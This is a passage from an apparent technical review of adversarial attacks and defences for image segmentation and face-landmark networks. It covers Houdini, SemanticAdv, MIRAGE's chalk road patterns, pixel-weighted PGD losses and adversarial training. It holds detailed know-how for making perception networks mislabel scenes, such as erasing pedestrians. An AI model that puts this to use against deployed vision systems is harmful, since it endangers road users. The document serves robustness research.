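Cisse and colleagues tested their loss with added noise rather than natural-looking edits. They attacked an Hourglass pose network on 3,000 pictures and the segmentation network Dilation10 on the Cityscapes validation images. The table gives the typical size of the final noise in each attack, which ran for at most 300 steps. The figures appear to be on a scale of 0 to 1, where 0.0039 is one level out of 255.

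| Attack | Noise with the training loss | Noise with Houdini |
|---|---|---|
| Pose, any error | 0.0093 | 0.0048 |
| Pose, chosen pose | 0.0089 | 0.0079 |
| Segmentation, any error | 0.0117 | 0.0095 |
| Segmentation, chosen map | 0.0389 | 0.0392 |

Houdini halved the noise needed for untargeted attacks on pose estimation. It also reduced the share of correct joints to zero within about 100 steps, while attacks using the training loss had not done so after 300. The wrong poses looked like ordinary mistakes, such as swapped left and right limbs or joints taken from several people.

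SemanticAdv uses the Houdini loss for targeted attacks, where its advantage over the training loss is small or absent by the end. On segmentation, Houdini did help partway through, reaching a 50% change in mIoU with 27% less noise than the training loss. Forcing a chosen map took about four times as much noise as causing arbitrary errors, which fits the view that precise goals are harder to achieve.

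Cisse and colleagues show examples of targeted attacks but give no success rate for them. One attack swapped the predicted poses of a standing person and a person lying down. Others swapped the predicted segmentation maps of two Cityscapes streets or produced a map in the shape of a minion, a cartoon character. Xiao and colleagues did the same with Hello Kitty a year later.

### Turning the eyes and emptying a box

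SemanticAdv has two landmark tasks. "Rotating Eyes" turns the coordinates of the eyes 90 degrees counter-clockwise. "Out of Region" tries to push every landmark outside a box drawn on the picture. The target network is FAN, which predicts 68 landmarks. Landmark Breaker used noise to scatter the landmarks predicted by a network of the same design.

The paper's results for the eyes make sense if they measure the distance to the attacker's target, although the paper defines the measure as the NME, normalized by the square root of the face box's area. An NME defined this way should be a few percent on unaltered pictures and rise under attack. The reported value is 28.04% on unaltered pictures and falls under attack, and the paper marks lower values as better.

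The measure for the box has the same problem. The paper defines it as the share of landmarks outside the box, but marks lower values as better and reports a fall from 45.98% to 7.51%. An attack that pushes landmarks out of the box cannot reduce the share outside, so the reported percentages must be the share still inside.

Read in this way, the results are as follows. The last column converts the percentages into landmarks out of 68.

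| Edited attribute | Eyes: distance left to the target | Landmarks still inside the box | Out of 68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.04% | 45.98% | 31 |
| Arched eyebrows | 23.42% | 33.85% | 23 |
| Smile | 19.21% | 25.44% | 17 |
| Youth | 17.28% | 23.04% | 16 |
| Bangs | 15.99% | 20.03% | 14 |
| Rosy cheeks | 13.24% | 16.65% | 11 |
| Pale skin | 10.72% | 13.51% | 9 |
| Glasses | 8.58% | 7.51% | 5 |

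With glasses, the attack cut the distance between the detected and false eye positions by 69% and pushed about 26 of the 31 landmarks inside the box out of it. More than half of all the landmarks were already outside the box before the attack, so the edit accounts for only part of the 92.5% that ended up there.

The paper doesn't specify the centre of rotation for "Rotating Eyes", but the initial 28% suggests that both eyes turn about the midpoint between them, so the target probably has one eye above the other. On a face with pupils 70 pixels apart, outer eye corners 100 pixels apart and a square box of 200 pixels a side, turning each eye about its own centre would move the corners 21 pixels, or 11% of the box's side, and the points on the lids less. Turning both eyes about the midpoint would move each eye's centre 49 pixels, or 25%, which is far closer to 28%. The 28% must also be an average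 over the eye points alone, since including the other 56 landmarks, which the target leaves in place, would make it much smaller.

On the same face, the 8.58% left after the attack is 17 pixels, whereas a good detector typically misses by about 3 pixels. On average, the eye points did not land where the attacker wanted them. The added noise of Yao and colleagues did better on skull X-rays, leaving about 17% of the initial distance, compared with 31% here. As in that experiment, the average may include both points that reached their targets and points that never moved. SemanticAdv doesn't report how many reached their targets.

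An attack that misses its target by 17 pixels on average could corrupt a measure of eye closure, but the attacker could not choose the measured value, because the gap between the eyelids is far smaller than that error.

The seven edits rank in the same order on both tasks. The attack can alter the picture only where the original and edited versions differ, so it can change more when an edit covers more of the relevant area. Glasses cover the eyes and pale skin alters the whole face, while arched eyebrows change only a narrow strip. Similarly, in attacks on face recognition, edits to skin or hair colour worked better than edits to local shapes such as the mouth.

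There is no landmark result for the finished edits without optimised mixing. Glasses can hide the eye corners, so part of the effect could come from the edit itself rather than the mixing. Plain glasses might well make the predicted landmarks less accurate, but they are unlikely to shift them towards a rotated position.

### An extra car beside a pedestrian

For street scenes, the team attacked DRN-D-22, a segmentation network they fine-tuned on 256-by-256-pixel regions of Cityscapes images. A different editor draws street pictures from a label map. To attack a pedestrian, they added a car to the map near the person, encoded the original and edited maps, and searched for a mixture of features that changed the network's labels.

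SemanticAdv gives two examples in which inserting a car changed the network's labels. In one, the network no longer labelled the leftmost pedestrian, who is still visible in the picture. In the other, it labelled a cyclist as a pedestrian. Added noise has also achieved these two goals, erasing a person and relabelling an object. However, SemanticAdv does not report a success rate, the number of attempts, or how well the other labels were preserved.

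The examples also don't separate the effect of the car from that of the optimised mixture. If street scenes behave like faces, a normal car in the same place would have almost no effect. The attacker has to replace the camera's image with the one the decoder generated, so parking a real car next to a crossing would not reproduce this attack.

SemanticAdv's best-known results are on face recognition, where the attack makes a network accept one person as another. At a setting that allows one false match per thousand, it fooled the commercial service Face++ in 67.7% of attempts without querying it. It fooled another service, AliYun, in 36.5% of attempts. In a small test with ten people, it reduced the accuracy of a network trained to resist attacks to 10%, while PGD reduced it to 46.7%.

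None of this carries over to landmarks or segmentation. A recognition network reduces a face to a single list of numbers, and the attack succeeds once that list is close enough to another person's. The success rate also depends heavily on the threshold for a match. When the team used a strict threshold for both computing and testing the attack, at most 0.5% of attempts transferred between their own four networks. An attack on landmarks or segmentation has to move dozens of points to chosen positions or give thousands of pixels chosen labels. The team did not test whether either attack would work on a second network.

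### What edits do without an attacker

Image generators have improved greatly since SemanticAdv. Most are now diffusion models, which create or edit a picture by removing noise in many small steps. Testers use them to change a scene while leaving every object in place, so that the original annotations still apply. Testers don't optimise these edits to fool a network, so the edits serve as a baseline for the attacks.

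Suryanto, Adiputra and colleagues (2024), in *Cityscape-Adverse*, gave the Cityscapes images eight new kinds of weather, season and light with instructions such as "change the weather to rainy". People checked the edited validation images and rejected those in which the scene's structure had changed. The average mIoU of six networks fell from 78.8% to 61.2% across the eight conditions:

| Condition | Average mIoU |
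|---|---|
| Original | 78.8% |
| Spring | 71.5% |
| Fog | 69.0% |
| Dawn | 67.3% |
| Rain | 66.3% |
| Autumn | 63.2% |
| Night | 61.7% |
| Bright sun | 55.6% |
| Snow | 41.8% |

Cityscapes contains no snow, so a large drop in snow is unsurprising. Three older convolutional networks averaged 26.5% in those scenes, and three transformers averaged 57.1%. The IoU for terrain, such as grass beside the road, fell from 64.8% to 5.4%. Some of the loss may come from flaws in the generated images, because the checkers kept those with minor colour distortions.

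Editing single objects can also lower segmentation accuracy. In *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 13 networks on general photographs. Changing an object's material, for example to wood or metal, lowered the average mIoU from 83.2% to 60.0%, while changing its colour lowered it only to 80.5%. Shrinking or moving objects also had a modest effect. PSPNet's mIoU, for instance, fell from 67.4% to between 62.8% and 65.0%. Passing the pictures through the editor without changing any attribute lowered mIoU by about one point, so most of the drop to 60.0% came from the change of material itself.

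A natural-looking edit can thus degrade a whole segmentation even when it isn't designed as an attack, but such an edit gives no control over which pixels are mislabeled or which labels they get. *SemanticAdv* tried to gain that control, and later work has tried to do so with better generators.

### Searching for harmful edits

*Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents a face landmark attack similar to SemanticAdv's but more interpretable. The user names attributes in words, and the method finds a direction for each one in an image generator's internal space. It then optimises one strength per attribute, so it adjusts only as many values as there are attributes, instead of hundreds of thousands. Against a 98-point HRNet detector, the loss pulls the predicted landmarks towards random positions. Random targets suit the method because it aims to find which attributes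 confuse a detector, rather than to move a predicted eye to a chosen position.

*Unsupervised Model Diagnosis* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) removed the need to name attributes. Its method searches for a small set of edits that mislead a network across many generated pictures, much as a universal perturbation does with noise, then describes those edits using a model that links images and text. It can target both segmentation networks and landmark detectors, and the false output can be random or chosen. Other recent face attacks with diffusion models have a different aim. *DiffAttack* (2026), for example, edits faces to mislead recognition networks about identity rather than landmarks.

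The fullest results for camera-based segmentation come from *AdvSPADE* (2019), an older generator that creates whole scenes instead of editing one attribute. In a white-box test against a DRN network, it had a success rate of 84.4% and reduced the mIoU to 1%. The test was far larger than SemanticAdv's two examples, but collapsing the whole segmentation map is the least specific of the attack goals.

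Bouras, Makris and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis*, found that diffusion attacks of this unrestricted kind on segmentation had so far dealt only with 3D point clouds. They attacked networks that segment range images, in which each pixel stores the distance measured by a lidar, a laser scanner. Their diffusion model draws such an image from a label map in 50 steps. For the first half it works normally, so that a realistic scene takes shape. In the second half, each step ends with a nudge in the direction that increases the segmentation network's errors:

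$$z\leftarrow z+s\,\frac{\nabla_z L_{\text{adv}}}{\lVert\nabla_z L_{\text{adv}}\rVert}$$

Here $z$ is the model's compressed version of the unfinished image, and $s$ sets the size of the nudge. At a moderate setting, the attack reduced the mIoU of the network it used by 46.8% and that of a second network by 40.1%. At about the same strength and realism, SegPGD reduced them by 53.3% and 21.7%, so the generated images transferred better to the second network. But plain FGSM noise did at least as well, with reductions of 54.3% and 45.9% at nearly the same realism score.

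The two networks also performed very poorly before the attack, with an mIoU of only 9.2% and 18.9% on clean generated images, because they had learned from real scans. The results are therefore weak evidence about networks that work well. In the single targeted example, which aimed to turn road into sidewalk, the attack relabelled 35.8% of the road pixels as sidewalk and 13.1% as something else, and left 51.1% as road. Added noise has changed the labels of far larger shares of chosen pixels on camera images.

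### Shadows and wet roads

The most developed attack with realistic road edits targets neither landmarks nor segmentation. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*, attacked MapTR, a network that turns the pictures from six cameras into a map of lane dividers, road edges and crossings. Their method, MIRAGE, resembles SemanticAdv in that it searches an image generator's internal representation, but it has more ways of keeping the scene intact:

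1. Compress the real pictures into the diffusion model's internal code.
2. Add a small change to the code, followed by a moderate amount of noise.
3. Remove the noise in six steps while giving the model the true road layout, so that the lanes stay where they are.
4. Run MapTR on the result and compute the attack's loss.
5. Add a penalty unless the picture has moved towards a description such as "a wet road surface" and away from warped cars and buildings.
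6. Adjust the change from step 2 with a PGD update, and repeat 30 times.

The team tried to remove real road boundaries in 100 scenes and to add false ones in another 100. The table shows the change in the average number of boundaries that MapTR detected.

| Attack | Removing boundaries | Adding boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE | −4.7 (from 8.1) | +1.88 (from 9.0) |
| Added noise (PGD) | −5.9 | −1.82 |
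| Adversarial patch | −1.6 | −0.06 |

Noise removed slightly more boundaries than MIRAGE did, but only MIRAGE added any. The researchers attribute this to noise disrupting features without forming a coherent new one. Yet noise has made segmentation networks draw people, letters and a cartoon, so the failure may be due more to MapTR or this particular PGD attack than to noise in general. The count also includes boundaries anywhere on the map, so it does not measure how often a false one appeared at the chosen position, such as 6 metres ahead of the car.

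Two vision-language models rated 80% to 84% of MIRAGE's pictures as realistic, compared with 96% or more of the originals and 28% to 52% of those with added noise. Human judgements may differ. *SCOOTER* (2025) presents a framework for having people rate attack images, and it describes as naive its earlier expectation that diffusion attacks would outperform older attacks that alter colours.

An attacker could in principle put a shadow or a stain on a road, unlike an optimised feature map. Wang, Song and colleagues copied the main outlines of MIRAGE's patterns in sidewalk chalk on a closed road and filmed them with a camera rig. The chalk left out fine texture and sharp edges, but MapTR's detections still changed in the predicted direction, both in attacks meant to remove road elements and in attacks meant to add them. This was a proof of concept on one road, with patterns computed from MapTR's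 own weights. A comparable test for segmentation would need a painted pattern that makes the network miss a pedestrian without changing the label of the surrounding road.

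## How much accuracy survives the strongest attacks, and what do defences add?

An ordinary segmentation network loses almost all its accuracy if the attacker has its weights. In tests from May 2026, noise that changed no pixel value by more than one level out of 255 cut a street-scene network's mIoU from 68.6% to zero. Adversarial training, which means training a network on attacked images, forces the attacker to use more noise, but the best-documented gains come from tests on general photographs. Nearly all of these tests measure overall damage, which is a poor guide to whether an attacker can still erase one pedestrian from the network's output.

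### Early tests that stopped too soon

In 2017, some segmentation networks looked fairly hard to attack. Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017), in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, compared eight designs and found large differences in robustness. They recommended networks such as DeepLab v2, which processes each picture at three sizes, for safety-critical uses because of their "inherent robustness". They added that no network did well against attacks with repeated steps. Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026) write in *TsallisPGD* that early work of this kind nevertheless created a mistaken belief that segmentation models are naturally more robust than classifiers.

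Arnab and colleagues used short attacks, with one step at a budget of 0.25 or 0.5, two at 1, ten at 8 and 36 at 32. With only one step at the two smallest budgets, their iterative attack was the same as FGSM, and the scores match exactly. It cut PSPNet's mIoU on Cityscapes from 74.4% to 58.5% at a budget of 0.25 and to 40.2% at 1. Matyasko and colleagues used 300 steps and a better loss, and brought a PSPNet down to 5.6% at 0.25 and to zero at 1. Their network had a smaller feature extractor, and they used central crops instead of whole pictures at half size, but these differences can hardly explain such a large gap.

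In the 2017 results, one large FGSM step at a budget of 32 left PSPNet with an mIoU of 1.9% on Cityscapes, while the repeated attack left it with 4.3%. Small steps can reach any image that one large step can, so a repeated attack that runs long enough should do at least as much damage. Arnab and colleagues suspected that a peculiarity of the dataset explained the result, but it seems at least as likely that the attack took too few steps. DAG, a much longer attack also available that year, took up to 200 steps and had cut a network's mIoU on general photographs to 4.1%.

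An attack with a budget of 0.25 tests a network's sensitivity but isn't practical. Ordinary image files store pixel values as whole levels, so rounding removes a change of a quarter of a level. Noise with a budget of 1 can survive rounding.

Arnab and colleagues tested defences more carefully. They altered each attacked picture at random before it reached DeepLab v2, for example by compressing it, and these alterations often disrupted the noise. They then let the attacker account for this by averaging the gradient over ten random alterations. JPEG compression has no useful gradient, so they computed the gradient as if compression left the picture unchanged. The table gives the mIoU on PASCAL VOC's general photographs at a budget of 8. Without an attack, it was 73.9%.

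| Alteration | Attacker ignores it | Attacker allows for it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | – |
| JPEG compression | 47.7% | 19.7% |
| Blur | 43.5% | 18.4% |
| Random colour shifts | 33.5% | 15.7% |
| Random greyscale | 25.2% | 13.6% |

Compression seemed to triple the accuracy that remained under attack, but nearly all of the gain disappeared when the attacker expected it. JPEG's effect on Landmark Breaker's noise may also mostly disappear against an attacker who expects compression, since the original attack did not account for it.

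Another apparent defence was a conditional random field (CRF), a processing stage that encourages similar neighbouring pixels to share a label. FCN-8s resisted untargeted attacks better with a CRF than without one because the CRF made the network more confident. The average probability of its chosen label rose from 95.2% to 99.1%, which left the attack with very small gradients. Smoothing away isolated errors does not seem to be the cause, since stronger smoothing did not help. Arnab and colleagues got around the small gradients by computing the noise on the network without its CRF, or by aiming at each pixel's least likely class.

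### Why the usual loss wastes effort

The same property of the loss makes ordinary PGD inefficient against segmentation. The attack increases the cross-entropy, $-\log p$, averaged over all pixels, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. If $u$ is the network's raw score for that class, the gradient at one pixel is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial u}=-(1-p)$$

A pixel with $p$ = 0.99 therefore contributes a gradient of size 0.01, while a pixel with $p$ = 0.01 contributes one of size 0.99. The second pixel has 99 times as much influence on the attack, even though the network already labels it wrongly.

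Suppose the network still labels 900 of 1,000 pixels correctly, with $p$ = 0.99 for each, and mislabels the other 100, with $p$ = 0.01 for each. The correct pixels contribute 900 × 0.01 = 9 and the wrong ones 100 × 0.99 = 99, so most of each step goes into lowering $p$ further for pixels that are already mislabelled. An attack on a classifier doesn't have this problem, because it only has to change one label.

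In *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) prove that the size of the loss gradient at a pixel, taken over all classes, lies between two bounds that both rise as $p$ falls. Here $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct class, so pixels that are already misclassified tend to have large gradients, and the attack wastes effort on them. Running more steps partly compensates, but changing how much each pixel counts in the loss works better.

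### Changing the weights of the pixels

Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, split the loss into one sum over the correctly labelled pixels and another over the wrong ones:

$$L=(1-\lambda)\sum_{i\ \text{correct}}\ell_i+\lambda\sum_{i\ \text{wrong}}\ell_i,\qquad \lambda=\frac{t-1}{2T}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the cross-entropy at pixel $i$, $t$ is the current step and $T$ is the total number of steps. In an attack of 100 steps, only correctly classified pixels count at first. At step 51, $\lambda$ is 0.25 and a correctly classified pixel has three times the weight of a misclassified one, and by the end the weights are almost equal.

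DAG ignores pixels that are already misclassified throughout the attack, which is simpler but works less well. Gu and colleagues found that these pixels can return to their correct labels while the attack targets the remaining ones.

SegPGD's weight jumps when a pixel's label changes, however small the change in the probabilities. Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, use a smooth weight instead, the cosine similarity between the network's probabilities and the correct answer. Suppose there are three classes and the first is correct. If the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the weight is

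$$\frac{0.6}{\sqrt{0.6^2+0.3^2+0.1^2}}=0.88$$

If the correct class has 0.1 and the others have 0.6 and 0.3, the weight is 0.15. The method needs only a measure of similarity, so it also works on networks that predict numbers instead of classes.

Croce and colleagues tried two more losses. The first, masked cross-entropy, excludes a pixel whenever the model misclassifies it. The second is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. Its gradient shrinks to zero as $p$ approaches zero, so badly misclassified pixels contribute almost nothing, even without a mask.

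They also designed a version of the masked loss to lower mIoU. The mIoU depends on all test pictures together, so an attacker who works on one picture cannot minimise it directly. But a class's IoU can never exceed the share of its pixels that the network labels correctly:

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}\le\frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

The attacker can lower the right-hand side for each image separately by dividing each pixel's loss by the number of pixels in its class across the training images. If those images contain 100 times as many road pixels as person pixels, the loss on a person pixel then gets 100 times the weight of the loss on a road pixel.

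The full test, SEA, runs these three attacks for 300 steps each and keeps the most harmful combination of results. To avoid getting stuck, each attack starts with twice the permitted amount of noise for 90 steps, drops to one and a half times that amount for the next 90, and stays within the permitted amount for the rest.

### The TsallisPGD weight

Matyasko and colleagues replace cross-entropy with a family of losses that contains it as a special case. A number $q$ selects the member:

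$$L_q(p)=\frac{1-p^{\,1-q}}{1-q}$$

As $q$ approaches 1, this becomes $-\log p$. Differentiating both losses gives

$$\frac{dL_q}{dp}=-p^{-q},\qquad \frac{d(-\log p)}{dp}=-\frac{1}{p}$$

and the first is $p^{\,1-q}$ times the second. The new loss is therefore ordinary cross-entropy with a weight of $p^{\,1-q}$ on each pixel. Multiplying this weight by the cross-entropy gradient, $1-p$, gives the pull on a pixel's correct-class score.

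The table compares a confident pixel, whose correct class has a probability of 0.9, with an unconfident one, whose correct class has a probability of 0.1. The network usually mislabels the unconfident pixel even without an attack.

| q | Weight at p = 0.9 | Weight at p = 0.1 | Pull at p = 0.9 | Pull at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.729 | 0.001 | 0.073 | 0.0009 |
| −1 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.081 | 0.009 |
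| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1 (cross-entropy) | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

With cross-entropy, the attack pulls nine times as hard on the unconfident pixel. At $q$ = 0 it pulls equally on both, and at $q$ = −2 it pulls 81 times as hard on the confident one. The pull, $p^{\,1-q}(1-p)$, is greatest at

$$p^{*}=\frac{1-q}{2-q}$$

which is 0.75 for $q$ = −2 and 0.5 for $q$ = 0. A lower $q$ moves the attack's attention to pixels that are still safely correct, though a pixel with a probability very close to 1 has almost no gradient under any of these losses.

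No single value of $q$ worked best in every case, so the researchers tested six schedules for changing it on held-out images. They chose one that raises $q$ steadily from −2 to 1 over 300 steps. The attack focuses first on confident pixels, gives equal weight to the two pixels in the table at step 200, and ends with the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

### What is left after 300 steps

Matyasko and colleagues compared TsallisPGD with attacks using five other losses, giving every attack 300 steps, the same automatic choice of step size and SEA's shrinking budget. All were untargeted and white-box. The table shows the mIoU that three networks retained under attack: an ordinary PSPNet; a PSPNet trained with DDCAT, an early form of adversarial training; and a newer network trained with PIR-AT.

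| Network (mIoU without attack) | Budget ε | Cross-entropy | SegPGD | CosPGD | Masked | TsallisPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, ordinary (68.6%) | 0.25 | 12.9% | 9.2% | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| | 0.5 | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| | 1 | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Cityscapes, DDCAT (64.7%) | 0.25 | 34.9% | 34.1% | 32.1% | 32.8% | 32.8% |
| | 0.5 | 20.0% | 18.3% | 14.0% | 13.9% | 14.1% |
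| | 1 | 6.4% | 5.8% | 1.5% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| PASCAL VOC, PIR-AT (75.2%) | 4 | 65.5% | 64.7% | 65.0% | 65.8% | 64.7% |
| | 8 | 45.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% | 40.4% | 39.0% |
| | 12 | 23.2% | 11.6% | 12.6% | 10.1% | 9.7% |

TsallisPGD had the best average rank over 21 combinations of network and budget. On street scenes, though, the masked loss did at least as well as TsallisPGD in all six comparisons, and CosPGD did better than TsallisPGD in the three DDCAT comparisons. The large gain comes from replacing plain cross-entropy, and the choice among the newer losses matters less.

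SEA, a combination of attacks that takes three times as many steps, does more damage than any of these. Croce and colleagues had already used it to cut the PIR-AT network's accuracy to 34.6% at a budget of 8 and 5.5% at 12. The figures for TsallisPGD alone are therefore upper limits on the accuracy the network can keep under attack.

The robust network on PASCAL VOC kept most of its accuracy at sixteen times the budget that halved the DDCAT network's mIoU on Cityscapes. The two networks differ in dataset, design and training method, so this comparison does not show that a street-scene network trained with PIR-AT would do equally well. The street-scene results cover only one design, PSPNet, attacked with noise computed from its own weights. Results on other photographs also vary widely. On ADE20K, a harder collection of general scenes, a network with the same design and training as the PASCAL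 VOC one had an mIoU of 31.8% on clean pictures and 18.9% under TsallisPGD at a budget of 4.

### What adversarial training adds

Adversarial training on segmentation has the same weakness as the early tests. If the attack used in training is too short, the network learns to resist only short attacks. Gu and colleagues showed this with PSPNets trained on Cityscapes in different ways, which they then attacked with ordinary PGD at a budget of 8:

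| Training | No attack | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.0% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| DDCAT | 71.9% | 24.4% | 20.9% | 17.9% | 13.0% |
| PGD, 3 steps | 71.3% | 28.8% | 17.3% | 9.3% | 4.0% |
| SegPGD, 3 steps | 71.0% | 33.5% | 25.2% | 19.2% | 13.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 69.9% | 26.0% | 24.8% | 23.9% | 22.8% |
| SegPGD, 7 steps | 70.2% | 27.1% | 25.6% | 24.3% | 23.1% |

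A network trained with three PGD steps scores higher than DDCAT after ten steps of attack but much lower after 100. With seven training steps, scores barely fall as the attack gets longer, but the score on clean pictures drops by about four points.

Even a 100-step attack can be too weak a test. DDCAT, which uses extra network branches to handle different groups of pixels during training, kept 13.0% in this test at a budget of 8. In the newer comparison, it kept 2.1% under TsallisPGD at a budget of 1. An attack using plain cross-entropy left it with 6.4% at the same budget, so much of the difference comes from the better choice of steps rather than the new loss. On PASCAL VOC, Croce and colleagues reduced a DDCAT network to 0.1% at a budget of 2. The 23% for seven-step training may also shrink under a stronger attack.

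Longer attacks slow down training because each attack step needs another pass through the network. Training with five steps takes about six times as long as ordinary training. Developers usually start with a network trained to classify images from ImageNet, a large image collection. PIR-AT, from Croce and colleagues, reduces training time by starting with a classifier that has already had adversarial training, then training the whole segmentation network on attacked images. The table shows the effect on PASCAL VOC, measured with SEA. An epoch is one pass through the training images.

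| Starting classifier | Attack steps in training | Epochs | No attack | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 77.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 76.3% | 59.6% | 16.6% |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 75.9% | 60.8% | 21.0% |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 73.1% | 59.0% | 28.2% |
| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 75.5% | 64.8% | 35.1% |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 75.2% | 64.9% | 34.6% |

Fifty epochs of two-step adversarial training gave no protection when the model started from ordinary weights. With five steps, 300 epochs from ordinary weights matched 50 epochs from robust weights. PIR-AT, which starts from robust weights, therefore mainly saves training time and does not raise the limit of what adversarial training can achieve.

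This network lost only about two points on clean pictures, but the loss depends on the design. A PSPNet trained with PIR-AT had an mIoU of 68.9% on clean pictures, seven points below the DDCAT version. Its mIoU was 47.7% at an attack budget of 4 and 11.2% at 8. Those scores are far above DDCAT's zero but well below the newer design's, so some of the improvement evidently comes from the network rather than its training.

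*Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, January 2026) presents a method for street scenes called EroSeg-AT. Its training attack spreads from pixels that are easy to attack to harder ones. It starts with correctly labelled pixels where the model's confidence is below 80%, then raises that limit to 91% after one step, 96% after two and 98% after three. The idea is that errors at uncertain pixels, which often lie along the edges of objects, weaken the context the model uses to label neighbouring pixels.

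This order is nearly the reverse of TsallisPGD's, which starts with confident pixels. Song and colleagues report that attacking pixels with a confidence of 1 achieves little, but the gradient of cross-entropy is zero at those pixels, so the finding may reflect the loss more than the pixels.

With seven attack steps in training, EroSeg-AT gave these results on Cityscapes at a budget of 8:

| Network | Training | No attack | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
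|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3 | Ordinary | 60.1% | 4.0% | 1.5% |
| DeepLabV3 | PGD | 46.7% | 30.6% | 21.9% |
| DeepLabV3 | EroSeg-AT | 50.9% | 33.1% | 25.4% |
| PSPNet | Ordinary | 59.2% | 6.1% | 2.8% |
| PSPNet | PGD | 49.6% | 29.6% | 20.7% |
| PSPNet | EroSeg-AT | 51.6% | 31.6% | 21.4% |

EroSeg-AT beats ordinary adversarial training on both networks, but its lead on PSPNet is less than one point after 20 attack steps. It lowers accuracy on clean pictures by eight or nine points, and the networks were not very accurate to begin with. The scores were still falling between 10 and 20 steps, and the experiments did not include the longer attacks that revealed DDCAT's weakness. EroSeg-AT's accuracy under SEA or TsallisPGD is unknown.

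### Overall damage and chosen outputs

A low score under an untargeted attack does not mean the attacker can choose the output. In 2017, universal noise ruined PSPNet's output without producing the street scene the attacker wanted. Choosing the output usually takes more noise. When Mummadi and colleagues tested universal patterns on an ordinary network, producing a chosen street scene took more than twice the noise budget needed to cause untargeted errors.

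High pixel accuracy does not rule out a small, precise attack. Under SEA at a budget of 4, the PIR-AT network on PASCAL VOC labelled 88.6% of pixels correctly, compared with 92.7% without an attack. Unless a much stronger attack exists, an attacker can't replace a whole scene while changing so few labels. But in a picture of 1024 by 512 pixels, a drop of 4.1 percentage points is about 21,500 pixels. That is enough to mislabel about eighteen pedestrians 20 pixels wide and 60 high, which could be every person in the street.

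An attacker can also direct the damage towards rare classes. At a budget of 12, Croce and colleagues compared their ordinary masked loss with the version that gives rare classes more weight. The weighted attack left more pixels correct (36.9% instead of 31.5%) but produced a lower mIoU (6.7% instead of 10.3%), because it did less harm to common classes and more to rare ones. Pedestrians occupy few pixels in a street scene, so the scores for individual classes would matter more to a car maker than the average.

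Evidence on targeted attacks against robust networks is thin. Croce and colleagues give a single example, in which the attack tried to turn everything in an ADE20K picture into grass or sky with a budget of 2. It completely changed the ordinary network's segmentation map but hardly changed the robust network's. Mummadi and colleagues measured how well training protects against attacks that replace the whole scene. When the attacker made new noise for each picture, ordinary adversarial training more than tripled the budget needed to produce a chosen street scene. Their shared adversarial training, which protects better against universal noise, only about doubled it.

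Better weighting should help targeted attackers too. The targeted version of CosPGD gives most weight to the pixels that least resemble the target. Agnihotri and colleagues show an example with optical flow, the task of predicting how each pixel moves between two video frames, in which they tried to make the network predict no motion. With the same budget and number of steps, PGD achieved this in parts of the picture and CosPGD almost everywhere. A similar test that tried to change the pedestrian pixels in a robust street-scene network's output would measure the danger more directly than any of the scores above.

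Detection is another possible defence against targeted attacks, but the overlapping-crop check of Xiao and colleagues would probably miss a single erased person.

### Landmark detectors trained on altered faces

Zhu and colleagues brought adversarial training to face landmark detection in 2021, using an attacker to produce hard training examples. They wanted the detector to cope with difficult photographs, such as those of faces in poor light or partly hidden, rather than to defend against attacks.

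The attacker is a generator that receives a face and a map of its landmarks and adds visible changes. It learns by minimising

$$L_F=\frac{1}{E+0.1}$$

where $E$ is the detector's heatmap error on the altered face. A larger error gives a smaller loss, and the 0.1 stops the loss from growing without limit when the error is near zero. Two further terms penalise faces that look unreal and changes close to the landmarks. The detector then trains on both the original and the altered face, and the two networks take turns to improve.

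Visible changes can spoil a training example, for instance by giving the face a third eye. The method, sample-adaptive adversarial training, therefore gives each altered face its own weight:

$$\beta=\max\big(0,\ \ln(s+0.5)\big)$$

The similarity $s$ measures how closely the altered face resembles the original around the landmarks, and is 1 for identical pictures. An example with $s = 1$ gets a weight of 0.41, and one with $s = 0.7$ gets 0.18. Below 0.5, the weight is zero, so the example has no effect on the detector.

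The training made detectors more accurate. A single Hourglass network's NME on 300W, relative to the distance between the eyes, fell from 4.21% to 3.38%, and on the benchmark's hardest pictures it fell from 7.13% to 5.10%. On 300W test faces with blue medical masks drawn on, the error fell from 10.56% to 7.58%, although neither version of the detector had trained on them.

These tests used difficult pictures, but none was a deliberate attack computed to mislead the detector. In *Supplementary Material for Improving Robustness of Facial Landmark Detection*, Zhu, Li and colleagues say only that they believe the method can improve resistance to attacks.

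This method made landmark detectors more accurate on clean pictures, whereas adversarial training against worst-case noise made segmentation networks less accurate on them. The difference suggests that the method works mainly by providing varied training pictures. A detector that handles masks and shadows better could still fail against noise computed from its own weights, such as Landmark Breaker's. Running that attack on detectors trained with and without the method would show whether it protects against such noise.

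### Certified guarantees

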